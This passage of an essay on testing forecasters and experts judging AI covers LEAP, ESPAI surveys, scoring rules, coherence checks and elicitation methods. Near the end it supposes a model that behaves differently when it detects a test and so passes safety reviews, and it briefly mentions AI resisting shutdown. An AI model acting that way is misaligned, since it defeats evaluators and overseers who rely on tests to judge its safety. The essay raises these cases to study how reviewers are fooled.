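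More forecasts about AI can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Those questions should be more useful than an average over questions about hydrogen and benchmarks, because the participants said in advance why the answers would matter.

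### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is meant to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

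These are mostly people a government might consult. Twelve had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and ten were among the 200 most-cited researchers in the field. About 28% of those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Correcting for this did not meaningfully change the group's forecasts.

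Several of those forecasts already look too low.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
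| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps, by the end of 2030 | 20% chance | Solved in September 2026, but not yet by LEAP's rules |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The best model had solved 19% of them when LEAP gave panelists the question. The 94% figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares AI forecasts. Todd is also a member of the panel. LEAP asked for the highest score any model would have reached by the deadline, so weaker results later can't lower the answer. The organizers could still adjust it if they found that a model had trained on the problems. About 23% of experts had given a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, so some panelists did expect scores this high, though not necessarily this soon.

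The coding result is less impressive than it looks. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems, and the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, but none had solved more than one. Each extra problem solved raises the score by almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecast still seems to have been too low, since Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

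METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record for tasks completed with 80% success was 1.5 hours when its survey began on April 20, 2026. Experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. By May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts can't be scored until the year ends, but they implied less than half an hour of further progress in nearly eight months. Superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts did, predicting that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030.

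The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published overall accuracy scores for LEAP, and people tend to notice individual surprises more than forecasts that are going well.

Forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. If someone predicts that a score will reach 75% by 2030, a higher score in 2026 would already show that the forecast was too low. A forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until 2030. So even if a panel's long-range forecasts were too high as often as too low, nearly all the mistakes visible in the first year or two would be forecasts that were too low. This bias affects most of LEAP's misses, but not the misses on the International Mathematical Olympiad or on questions with a 2025 deadline.

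### When is a mathematics problem solved?

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked 277 experts about the other six (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by the end of 2040.

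About a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the company had written its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

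*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof-checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organizations that work on Lean also endorsed the proof that day.

Even so, LEAP's question can remain open. Under the rules given by Murphy and colleagues, the answer is "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports a solution found by AI or by people who say that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists judge the AI's part to be original, important and probably impossible without AI. Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is "no". Todd thinks formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could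 take several years.

This could produce some odd scores. Todd gave a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". If the Clay Institute reports nothing by then, his Brier score on that question will be 0.005, almost perfect. If it reports a solution in time, his score will be 0.86, though his understanding of AI in 2025 was the same in both cases. When a rule and the event it is supposed to track give different results, a tester should report both scores and explain the difference.

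Settlement rules can also make forecasters look more impressed by AI than they are. In another LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them expected this for reasons that had little to do with forecasting ability. For example, AI systems get many attempts, so one might beat the score by luck. An early date on that question is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster expects AI to have good judgment soon.

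### Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones. It first ran in 2016, then again in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The headline date is usually the year when the combined curve reaches 50%.

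Those dates can move quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers' median date for AI that matches people across the board moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, which accounts for almost all of its shift from 2061 to 2047. (The wording of the questions can move the dates even more.) The revision was in the right direction if AI was progressing faster than people had expected, but it also suggests that nobody should have relied heavily on the earlier figure.

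More than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 round. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI solved one 28 years earlier.

A median date alone is not enough to tell how bad that forecast was. One researcher might have given 50% by 2054 and 15% by 2026, while another gave the same 50% but only 0.1% by 2026. Their logarithmic scores for what happened by 2026 would be 1.9 and 6.9 (higher is worse), because the second researcher had nearly ruled it out. Telling such researchers apart would require each person's survey answers.

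*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round, noted that researchers expected many milestones within ten years, so the results would give evidence of individual experts' reliability. Those ten years have passed. Scoring each respondent on the milestones would be more useful for finding incompetence than comparing group medians with events again.

### Forecasts that were about right, and some that were too fast

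In late 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI, began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with what happened.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
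| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Neither a belief that AI would be a big deal nor a belief that it wouldn't explains all of these results.

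Most of these people expected AI to advance quickly and were worried about it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their record shows that worried people can make good short-range forecasts, but it doesn't confirm their worries. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

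Some forecasters also had better information than others. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* separates the people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model from those who answered afterward. By the end of 2024, o3 had passed the earlier group's median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025. The later group knew about o3's score of 24% and gave much higher forecasts. The overall median of 40% was excellent partly because it included these later forecasts, so a tester who ignored the dates would mistake the later group's better information for better judgment.

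Leaders of AI companies have made some of the best-known forecasts that predicted AI progress too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small site that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one out of five doesn't fairly estimate how often such people are right. Musk also called his prediction only "increasingly likely", so a tester would have to guess what probability he meant.

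Todd is kinder to the company leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A year's delay may not matter much to a government preparing for the next decade, but it might matter a great deal to an investor or a programmer choosing a job.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, also overestimated the overall pace but underestimated revenue. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. But the scenario's largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He also correctly expected most of the economy to carry on much as before. A person's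 accuracy can differ considerably across benchmarks, revenue and jobs, so it is better to apply "too fast" and "too slow" to individual forecasts than to the people who make them.

### Incompetence, shared error or a reasonable forecast

Forecasters seem to have repeatedly made a *shared error* about AI benchmarks, meaning a mistake that most of a group makes in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts two forecasting contests run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, professional forecasters' predictions of scores on MATH and MMLU were too low. Their predictions in a contest about 2023 were also too low, and AI experts' predictions were lower still. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated MATH and MMLU scores, but there the superforecasters were further off than the experts. Since both kinds of forecaster made this mistake in different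 years, it probably has more to do with the subject than with a few people's lack of skill.

Averaging does very little to fix a shared error. Suppose 50 people predict a benchmark score that turns out to be 80. They all believe progress will be slower than it is, which lowers every forecast by 20 points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. A typical person's squared error is then

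20² + 10² = 500,

while the squared error of the group's average is about

20² + 10²/50 = 402.

Averaging the panel's forecasts removes nearly all of the forecasters' individual error but none of the error they share. Someone who correctly predicted 80 would be two standard deviations above the rest of the panel, so an official who judged competence by agreement with the panel would reject its best forecaster.

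Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct forecast is not enough to show that he knew something the others didn't.

When forecasters share an error, a tester can still look for individual incompetence by comparing each person with others who answered the same questions at the same time.

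| Question | Result | Panel's median | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a mathematics benchmark | 90% | 60% | 62% | 35% |
| Score on a coding benchmark | 70% | 50% | 47% | 30% |
| Workers who use AI every week | 40% | 45% | 44% | 70% |
| New cars that are electric | 25% | 27% | 28% | 50% |
| Average error (points) | | 14 | 14.5 | 37.5 |

Dana's errors were similar to the panel's. On mathematics, for example, she was 28 points too low and the panel was 30 points too low. Eli was much further off on every question, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a single wrong belief about the speed of AI can't explain his record. If the pattern continued over many more questions, and his ranges were narrow, the tester would have good reason to doubt his judgment.

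If the whole panel is incompetent, Dana will look fine compared with the other panelists, so the tester also needs a standard from outside the group. One option is a simple trend rule that uses only the information available on the day of the forecast. If the rule would have been much more accurate, the panel missed something it could have known. If the rule would also have failed, the forecast may have been reasonable, because few people could have foreseen what happened.

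Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow, and they illustrate the difference. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible. If two trends lead to 40% and 80% and each seems equally likely, a best guess of 60% will be 20 points off whichever comes true. A careful forecaster would show this uncertainty with a wide range, and the tester should check whether the range was wide enough before criticizing the best guess.

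His other reason was a mistake. He had not fully appreciated that when a score grows by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score has gone from 5% to 10% to 20%, adding another ten points gives a forecast of 30%, while doubling it gives 40%. The doubling has to slow down eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. Todd says that he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. This is his own assessment, so it deserves some caution, but someone who finds and fixes a flaw in their own reasoning does not have *unrecognized* incompetence, at least about that flaw.

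Written reasons can also reveal mistakes that don't depend on the outcome. In the AI Digest survey, some people forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum of about 1.82, so they would have been wrong however fast AI had improved. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit. On Cybench, by contrast, some forecasters made the plausible but mistaken argument that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

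LEAP is probably the best source for telling these cases apart, because the same people answer every month, explain their forecasts in writing and will eventually see many of them settled. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanation. If the organizers scored each person against both their peers and a trend rule, they could find out whether the people who missed in 2025 miss again in 2027. A person who keeps doing worse than others on unrelated subjects, with the same information, probably lacks skill. If everyone predicts progress that is too slow at first but gets it about right after seeing the results, the early misses were probably a shared error that people could learn from.

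### Speed and danger

Being wrong about how fast AI improves does not make someone wrong about how dangerous it is. A rough formula for the risk from advanced AI by 2040 is

chance of catastrophe = chance that advanced AI arrives by then × chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a worried researcher and a skeptic both gave advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. The worried researcher thinks that if it arrives, it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the skeptic thinks 1%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are therefore 10% and 0.2%. If both should have given advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving, their overall estimates should have been four times higher, at 40% and 0.8%. This correction doesn't show which of them was right about the danger. Faster progress could also change the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe once it arrives, for example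 by leaving less time for safety research, but an expert would need a separate argument for how much.

The same is true of people who expected too much. The AI Forecast Ledger also includes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which hadn't happened by the date he gave. Hinton is a pioneer of modern AI and now one of the best-known people warning about it. His mistake is a fair reason to discount his next forecast about how soon AI will replace a profession, but a poor reason to dismiss his arguments about what might happen if AI became smarter than people.

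Some forecasts concern danger more directly than forecasts of mathematics scores do. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating that year. According to Epoch AI, the forecasters had mainly underestimated how much models could help non-specialists.

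In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, most experts thought AI was years away from a result on a virology test that a model had reached by the time the study came out. Epoch AI says that both the biology experts and the superforecasters in a study of this kind drastically underestimated how much AI could help. If the model reached that result after the experts answered, their forecast was wrong, but if it had already done so, they didn't know what AI could currently do, and a few factual questions could have exposed that gap.

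A biologist who wrongly predicted that AI was years away from passing the virology test should look again at any risk estimate that relied on that prediction. How much the estimate should change depends on factors the test doesn't measure, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, whether they could get the materials, and how much practical laboratory skill they would still need. The biologist may know far more about these factors than the people who build the models do.

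## Checking judgments when no answer is available

Scoring forecasts and asking seed questions both require a known answer, and nobody has one yet for the chance of an AI catastrophe. A tester can still expose faulty judgments by comparing an expert's answers with each other, with the same expert's answers on another day, and with other people's answers.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so the later date should never get the lower probability. Only one company can be the first to build artificial general intelligence, so the companies' probabilities of being first shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Someone who gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe should give a 90% chance of avoiding one. Answers that obey rules like these are *coherent*.

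A tester can fault incoherent forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that an AI accident will kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and a 20% chance that one will by 2050. Forecasting 30% for both dates would give a better Brier score whatever happens.

| When the accident happens | Brier score for 40% and 20% | Brier score for 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
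| Between 2030 and 2050 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Not by 2050 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

This doesn't make 30% right for either date. The expert may have had a good reason for one of the two original numbers, and the tester can't tell which.

One participant in the 2022 tournament later wrote in an online comment that other participants had made this mistake, giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. The commenter also remembered someone estimating that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. These anecdotes rest on one person's memory, and the commenter didn't know whether the organizers had removed such answers from the results.

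Participants in a survey about AI's effects on the US economy forecast economic growth overall and also under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If someone expects growth of 2%, 3% and 5% in the three scenarios, an overall forecast of 6% makes no sense. The organizers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers looked odd and invited them to revise. They still had to leave out the growth forecasts of 13 of these 159 people. They also left out 140 of 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise.

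How an expert responds to such an email may be more informative than the original mistake. An expert who corrects the two numbers after seeing them side by side was probably careless or misread the question. But if they understand the question and still insist that an event is more likely by 2030 than by 2050, they lack a basic skill and can't see it.

Passing a coherence check is much less informative than failing one. An expert who gives catastrophe a 95% chance by 2030 and 99% by 2050 is coherent, and so is one who gives 0.001% and 0.002%, yet at least one of them is badly wrong.

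### When the wording changes the answer

Asking a question in more than one way shows whether equivalent questions get similar answers. ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, randomly assigns people different versions of a question. In 2023, it asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

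The researchers who ran the survey don't know why. The questions differed slightly, since only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the one about occupations, people had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to choose a later date.

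The survey also asked for answers in two forms. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The raw answers in Adamczewski's analysis show how much the form mattered.

| Event | Median number of years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
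|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% |

Researchers who gave years typically thought there was a 50% chance that within 20 years machines would be able to do every task. Those who gave probabilities typically put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 30%, and their median didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

People can quote either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on how close they want AI to sound. Adamczewski found that people have quoted 2047 far more often. Adamczewski's combined forecast from the questions about tasks and occupations reaches 50% probability in 2073.

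Wording also affected answers about extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary by the group that runs ESPAI, gives results for three versions of the question. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others were asked only about such disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower question should not have had the higher median, because the broader one covers all the same disasters and more.

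However, the medians exaggerate this difference. The share of researchers who answered at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because people tend to give round numbers, that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A four-point difference between groups of 1,321 and 661 people could be chance. The average answer also rose, from 16.2% to 19.4%, perhaps because naming a way for things to go wrong makes a disaster easier to imagine.

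A survey of college graduates, which *Thousands of AI Authors* cites as an extreme case, found a far larger effect. When asked for the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median person said 5%. When asked for odds of "1 in X" and shown the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median person said 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but they could still be affected.

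Because ESPAI assigned the versions at random, the groups should have had similar opinions. Gaps as large as those in the dates therefore show that the questions changed at least some people's answers. Suppose the average probability is 40% with one wording and 20% with another. The wording might shift everyone's answer by 20 points, or it might shift a quarter of people's answers by 80 points and leave the rest unchanged. Each person saw only one version, so the results can't distinguish these cases or show that any particular researcher was incoherent. To test one expert, a tester has to give that person both versions, preferably weeks apart and mixed in with other questions.

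### Rating the same case twice

Someone who can judge AI safety should give different ratings to cases that differ in important ways, and about the same rating to the same case when they see it again. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined these two requirements in the *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index*, which divides the variation in a judge's ratings between different cases by the variation in their repeated ratings of the same case.

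There are several ways to measure these differences, and a common one is to use variances. If a judge rates each of *k* cases twice, the index is

[2 × Σ(*m* − *M*)²/(*k* − 1)] / [Σ*d*²/(2*k*)],

where *m* is the judge's average rating for a case, *M* is their average over all the cases, and *d* is the difference between their two ratings of the same case.

Suppose three judges read four *safety cases*, which are developers' written arguments that their systems are safe enough to release. The judges rate how convincing each case is from 0 to 100, then rate them all again a month later.

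| Safety case | Nadia | Tom | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 25 | 20, 60 | 85, 75 |
| B | 45, 35 | 70, 30 | 55, 65 |
| C | 55, 65 | 40, 80 | 45, 35 |
| D | 85, 75 | 50, 50 | 15, 25 |
| Index | 26.7 | 0.2 | 26.7 |

Nadia's averages for the four cases are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and her overall average is 50. The top of the fraction is 2 × (900 + 100 + 100 + 900)/3 = 1,333. Her two ratings of each case differ by 10 points, so the bottom is 400/8 = 50, and the index is 1,333/50 = 26.7.

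Tom's two ratings of a case differ by 40 points in three of the four cases, while his averages for the four cases vary little (40, 50, 60 and 50). His index is 133/600, or about 0.2. Someone rating at random would usually get an index near 1, although with only four cases about one random rater in 20 would get more than 6.6. If Tom was sure of his ratings on both occasions and learned nothing new in between, he was overconfident.

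Victor's ratings are exactly the reverse of Nadia's, so his index is the same as hers. Perhaps he trusts long documents, and the weakest safety case is the longest. If so, he will make the same mistake every time, and that consistency raises his index. Weiss and Shanteau call the numerator "discrimination", but unlike the discrimination that forecasters need, it doesn't depend on whether the better cases get the higher ratings.

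A tester who suspects Victor's problem could give him two versions of a safety case that differ only in length. If he rates the longer one higher, he is paying attention to the wrong thing. But the tester has to know what should affect the rating, and an official who also thinks longer cases are safer would never think to run this check.

Judges can also look consistent because they remember their earlier answers. Changing the names, reordering the sections, and waiting a few weeks before asking again make those answers harder to remember.

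### Asking people what others will say

In some methods, people predict other people's answers. The simplest is to choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group expected. For example, many people wrongly believe that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. If 100 people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital and 60 said yes, a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

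Each person also predicts how many of the others will say yes. Those who think it is Philadelphia see no reason for doubt and predict 80% on average. Those who know about Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, and predict 70%. The average prediction is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%.

Only 60% said yes, and 40% said no. The group expected 24% to say no, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

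The method assumes that people who are right can foresee the others' mistake, while people who are wrong don't realize how many others know better. The psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues, who invented the method, found that it made fewer errors than majority voting on several kinds of question, including state capitals and whether skin lesions were cancerous. All of these questions had known answers, so the results aren't direct evidence that the method works for AI risk.

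The surprisingly popular answer can also be a delusion. Suppose 8% of people believe a conspiracy theory and guess that 20% of others do too, while everyone else guesses 3%. The average prediction is about 4%, so the theory is surprisingly popular because its actual support is 8%. If more AI researchers than expected think that advanced AI would resist being shut down, they may have seen evidence that the others have missed, or the two camps may not talk to each other much. The same would be true if the surprisingly popular view were that AI is harmless.

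*Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, uses the same two questions to score each person. The score is

ln(actual share who gave your answer / average predicted share for it) + Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share),

where the sum covers all the possible answers. The first part rewards people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part penalizes bad predictions of what others would say.

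In the Pennsylvania example, Prelec's formula uses a geometric average of the predictions, which is 75.8% for yes and 23.5% for no. A typical person who said yes and predicted 80% gets −0.23 for the answer and −0.10 for the prediction, a total of about −0.34 (the parts are rounded). A typical person who said no and predicted 70% gets 0.53 for the answer and −0.02 for the prediction, a total of 0.51.

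The idea is that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes that a proposed safety method works will tend to expect more people to share that belief than a doubter would, and so should expect their true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. In theory, honesty is therefore the best strategy, provided that everyone else is honest too and that everyone started from the same beliefs before receiving their own information.

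Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. People often start from very different beliefs. They can also earn at least as much by agreeing on a false answer as by telling the truth. In an experiment with a related method, participants quickly learned to do this, and people who received a fixed payment were more honest.

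Most tests of Bayesian truth serum have not really tested the formula, because the experimenters didn't explain it and just told people that honesty would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people who gave away real money donated 44% of their earnings. People who only said what they would donate claimed 77%, but this fell to 47% when the experimenters told them that honesty would earn them the most.

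A little evidence supports the scoring itself. In another experiment, people said which names and terms they recognized from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honest answers would score higher, but they saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items as the survey went on.

Even a perfect truth serum would be of limited use against unrecognized incompetence, because people with this problem usually believe what they say. It might stop a company scientist from lying to a regulator, but it wouldn't correct a reviewer who sincerely underestimates a risk.

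*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasts that are close to another group's median forecast, ideally that of a skilled group. For example, if the other group's median chance of a disaster is 4%, someone who said 5% scores better than someone who said 15%. The method assumes that forecasters see the other group's median as a good guide to the truth, so that the best way to predict it is to work out the right answer. It also assumes that they don't coordinate on an easier answer.

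The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from a trial in which 1,284 people recruited online each did ten forecasting tasks. One group got no reward for accuracy, another earned more for being close to the truth, and a third, the reciprocal scoring group, earned more for being close to the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The reciprocal scoring group was significantly more accurate than the group with no reward. It was slightly less accurate than the group paid for accuracy, but that difference could have been due to chance. These two groups also spent as long on the tasks and consulted as many sources as each other.

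Lehmann points out that these people were predicting the answers of a group they could expect to be much better than themselves. An AI expert who thinks that superforecasters don't understand AI has no such expectation. Suppose this expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% and is sure the superforecasters will say 2%. With a squared penalty, the expert is penalized (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.032 for an honest answer and nothing for saying 2%. Similarly, a skeptic who expects a worried group to give a higher number has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

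The same problem can discourage people from sharing what only they know. Lehmann describes a simpler scheme that pays people for giving matching labels to a picture. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx can expect to earn more by writing "lynx", because other people probably won't know which kind it is. Comparing whole groups reduces this problem, since a group's median can draw on more knowledge, but experts may still keep quiet about evidence they think the other group has missed.

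The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Its superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among the 20% with the best reciprocal scores was 0.088%. Those scores alone don't show that the lower figure is more accurate. The organizers say there is some evidence that people who do well on reciprocal scoring also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for events decades away.

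### A share that readers took for a probability

Questions about other people's answers are easy to misread. In 2025, LEAP, the monthly panel on AI, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels and outperform any freelance software engineer. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

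The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the figure is a share of panelists, not a probability. Two experts could both answer 23% and have quite different expectations.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened | 95% | 92% |
| Share who would choose it if it didn't happen | 15% | 0% |
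| Expected share | 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23% | 0.25 × 92% + 0.75 × 0% = 23% |

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so both experts do best by giving the expected share. Someone who knew only their answers could not tell that Expert 2 thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as Expert 1 does.

Outside readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report in late 2025. In the corrected version, 23% is the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not fix the data, because some participants had probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster who took the survey said so.

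The institute had a sensible reason for asking about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the organizers can score the forecasts by counting the panelists who say it was. The institute also argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, which rested on many other questions.

Asking experts separately for their own probability of rapid progress and for a prediction of the panel's vote would have avoided the confusion. Without both numbers, a tester might see Expert 1 give 10% in an interview and 23% in the survey and wrongly conclude that the expert is incoherent.

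### Why shared error gets through

Suppose 50 reviewers have to decide whether a model is safe to release, and none of them knows that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The model has passed all its tests, so they all call it safe and put the chance of serious misbehavior at 1% in the first year and 3% within five years. These answers are coherent, and the reviewers give similar ratings when they see the same case again. They also give much lower ratings to models that failed their tests, so they score well on the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index. They can predict each other's answers almost perfectly.

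The checks can catch a reviewer who contradicts themselves, rates the same evidence differently from one month to the next, or doesn't know what colleagues think. But these reviewers are consistent and agree with each other, so they would pass. Because the checks don't compare judgments with what the model will actually do, a panel of worried reviewers who had all mistaken a role-played plot for a real one would pass just as easily.

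The surprisingly popular method can work if a few reviewers recognize the problem. Suppose five of the 50 reviewers know about it and say that the model is unsafe. They predict that 10% of the panel will agree with them, while the other 45 predict 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, but 10% actually say "unsafe", so "unsafe" is the surprisingly popular answer. Reciprocal scoring would penalize the same five people for answering honestly. If one of them puts the chance of misbehavior in the first year at 30% and the reference group's median is 1%, the penalty is (0.30 − 0.01)² = 0.084, while the reviewers who missed the problem and answered 1% receive no penalty.

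## Testing knowledge of the arguments and of AI systems

Asking whether a model can behave differently when it detects a test would expose the 50 reviewers who trusted a passed safety test. Questions about subject knowledge can reveal gaps like this in a minute, even though nobody knows the answer to the target question. Interpreting the gaps is harder, because an expert may be right about a conclusion without having heard the argument for it, or may know all the arguments and judge them badly.

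### What AI experts say they know

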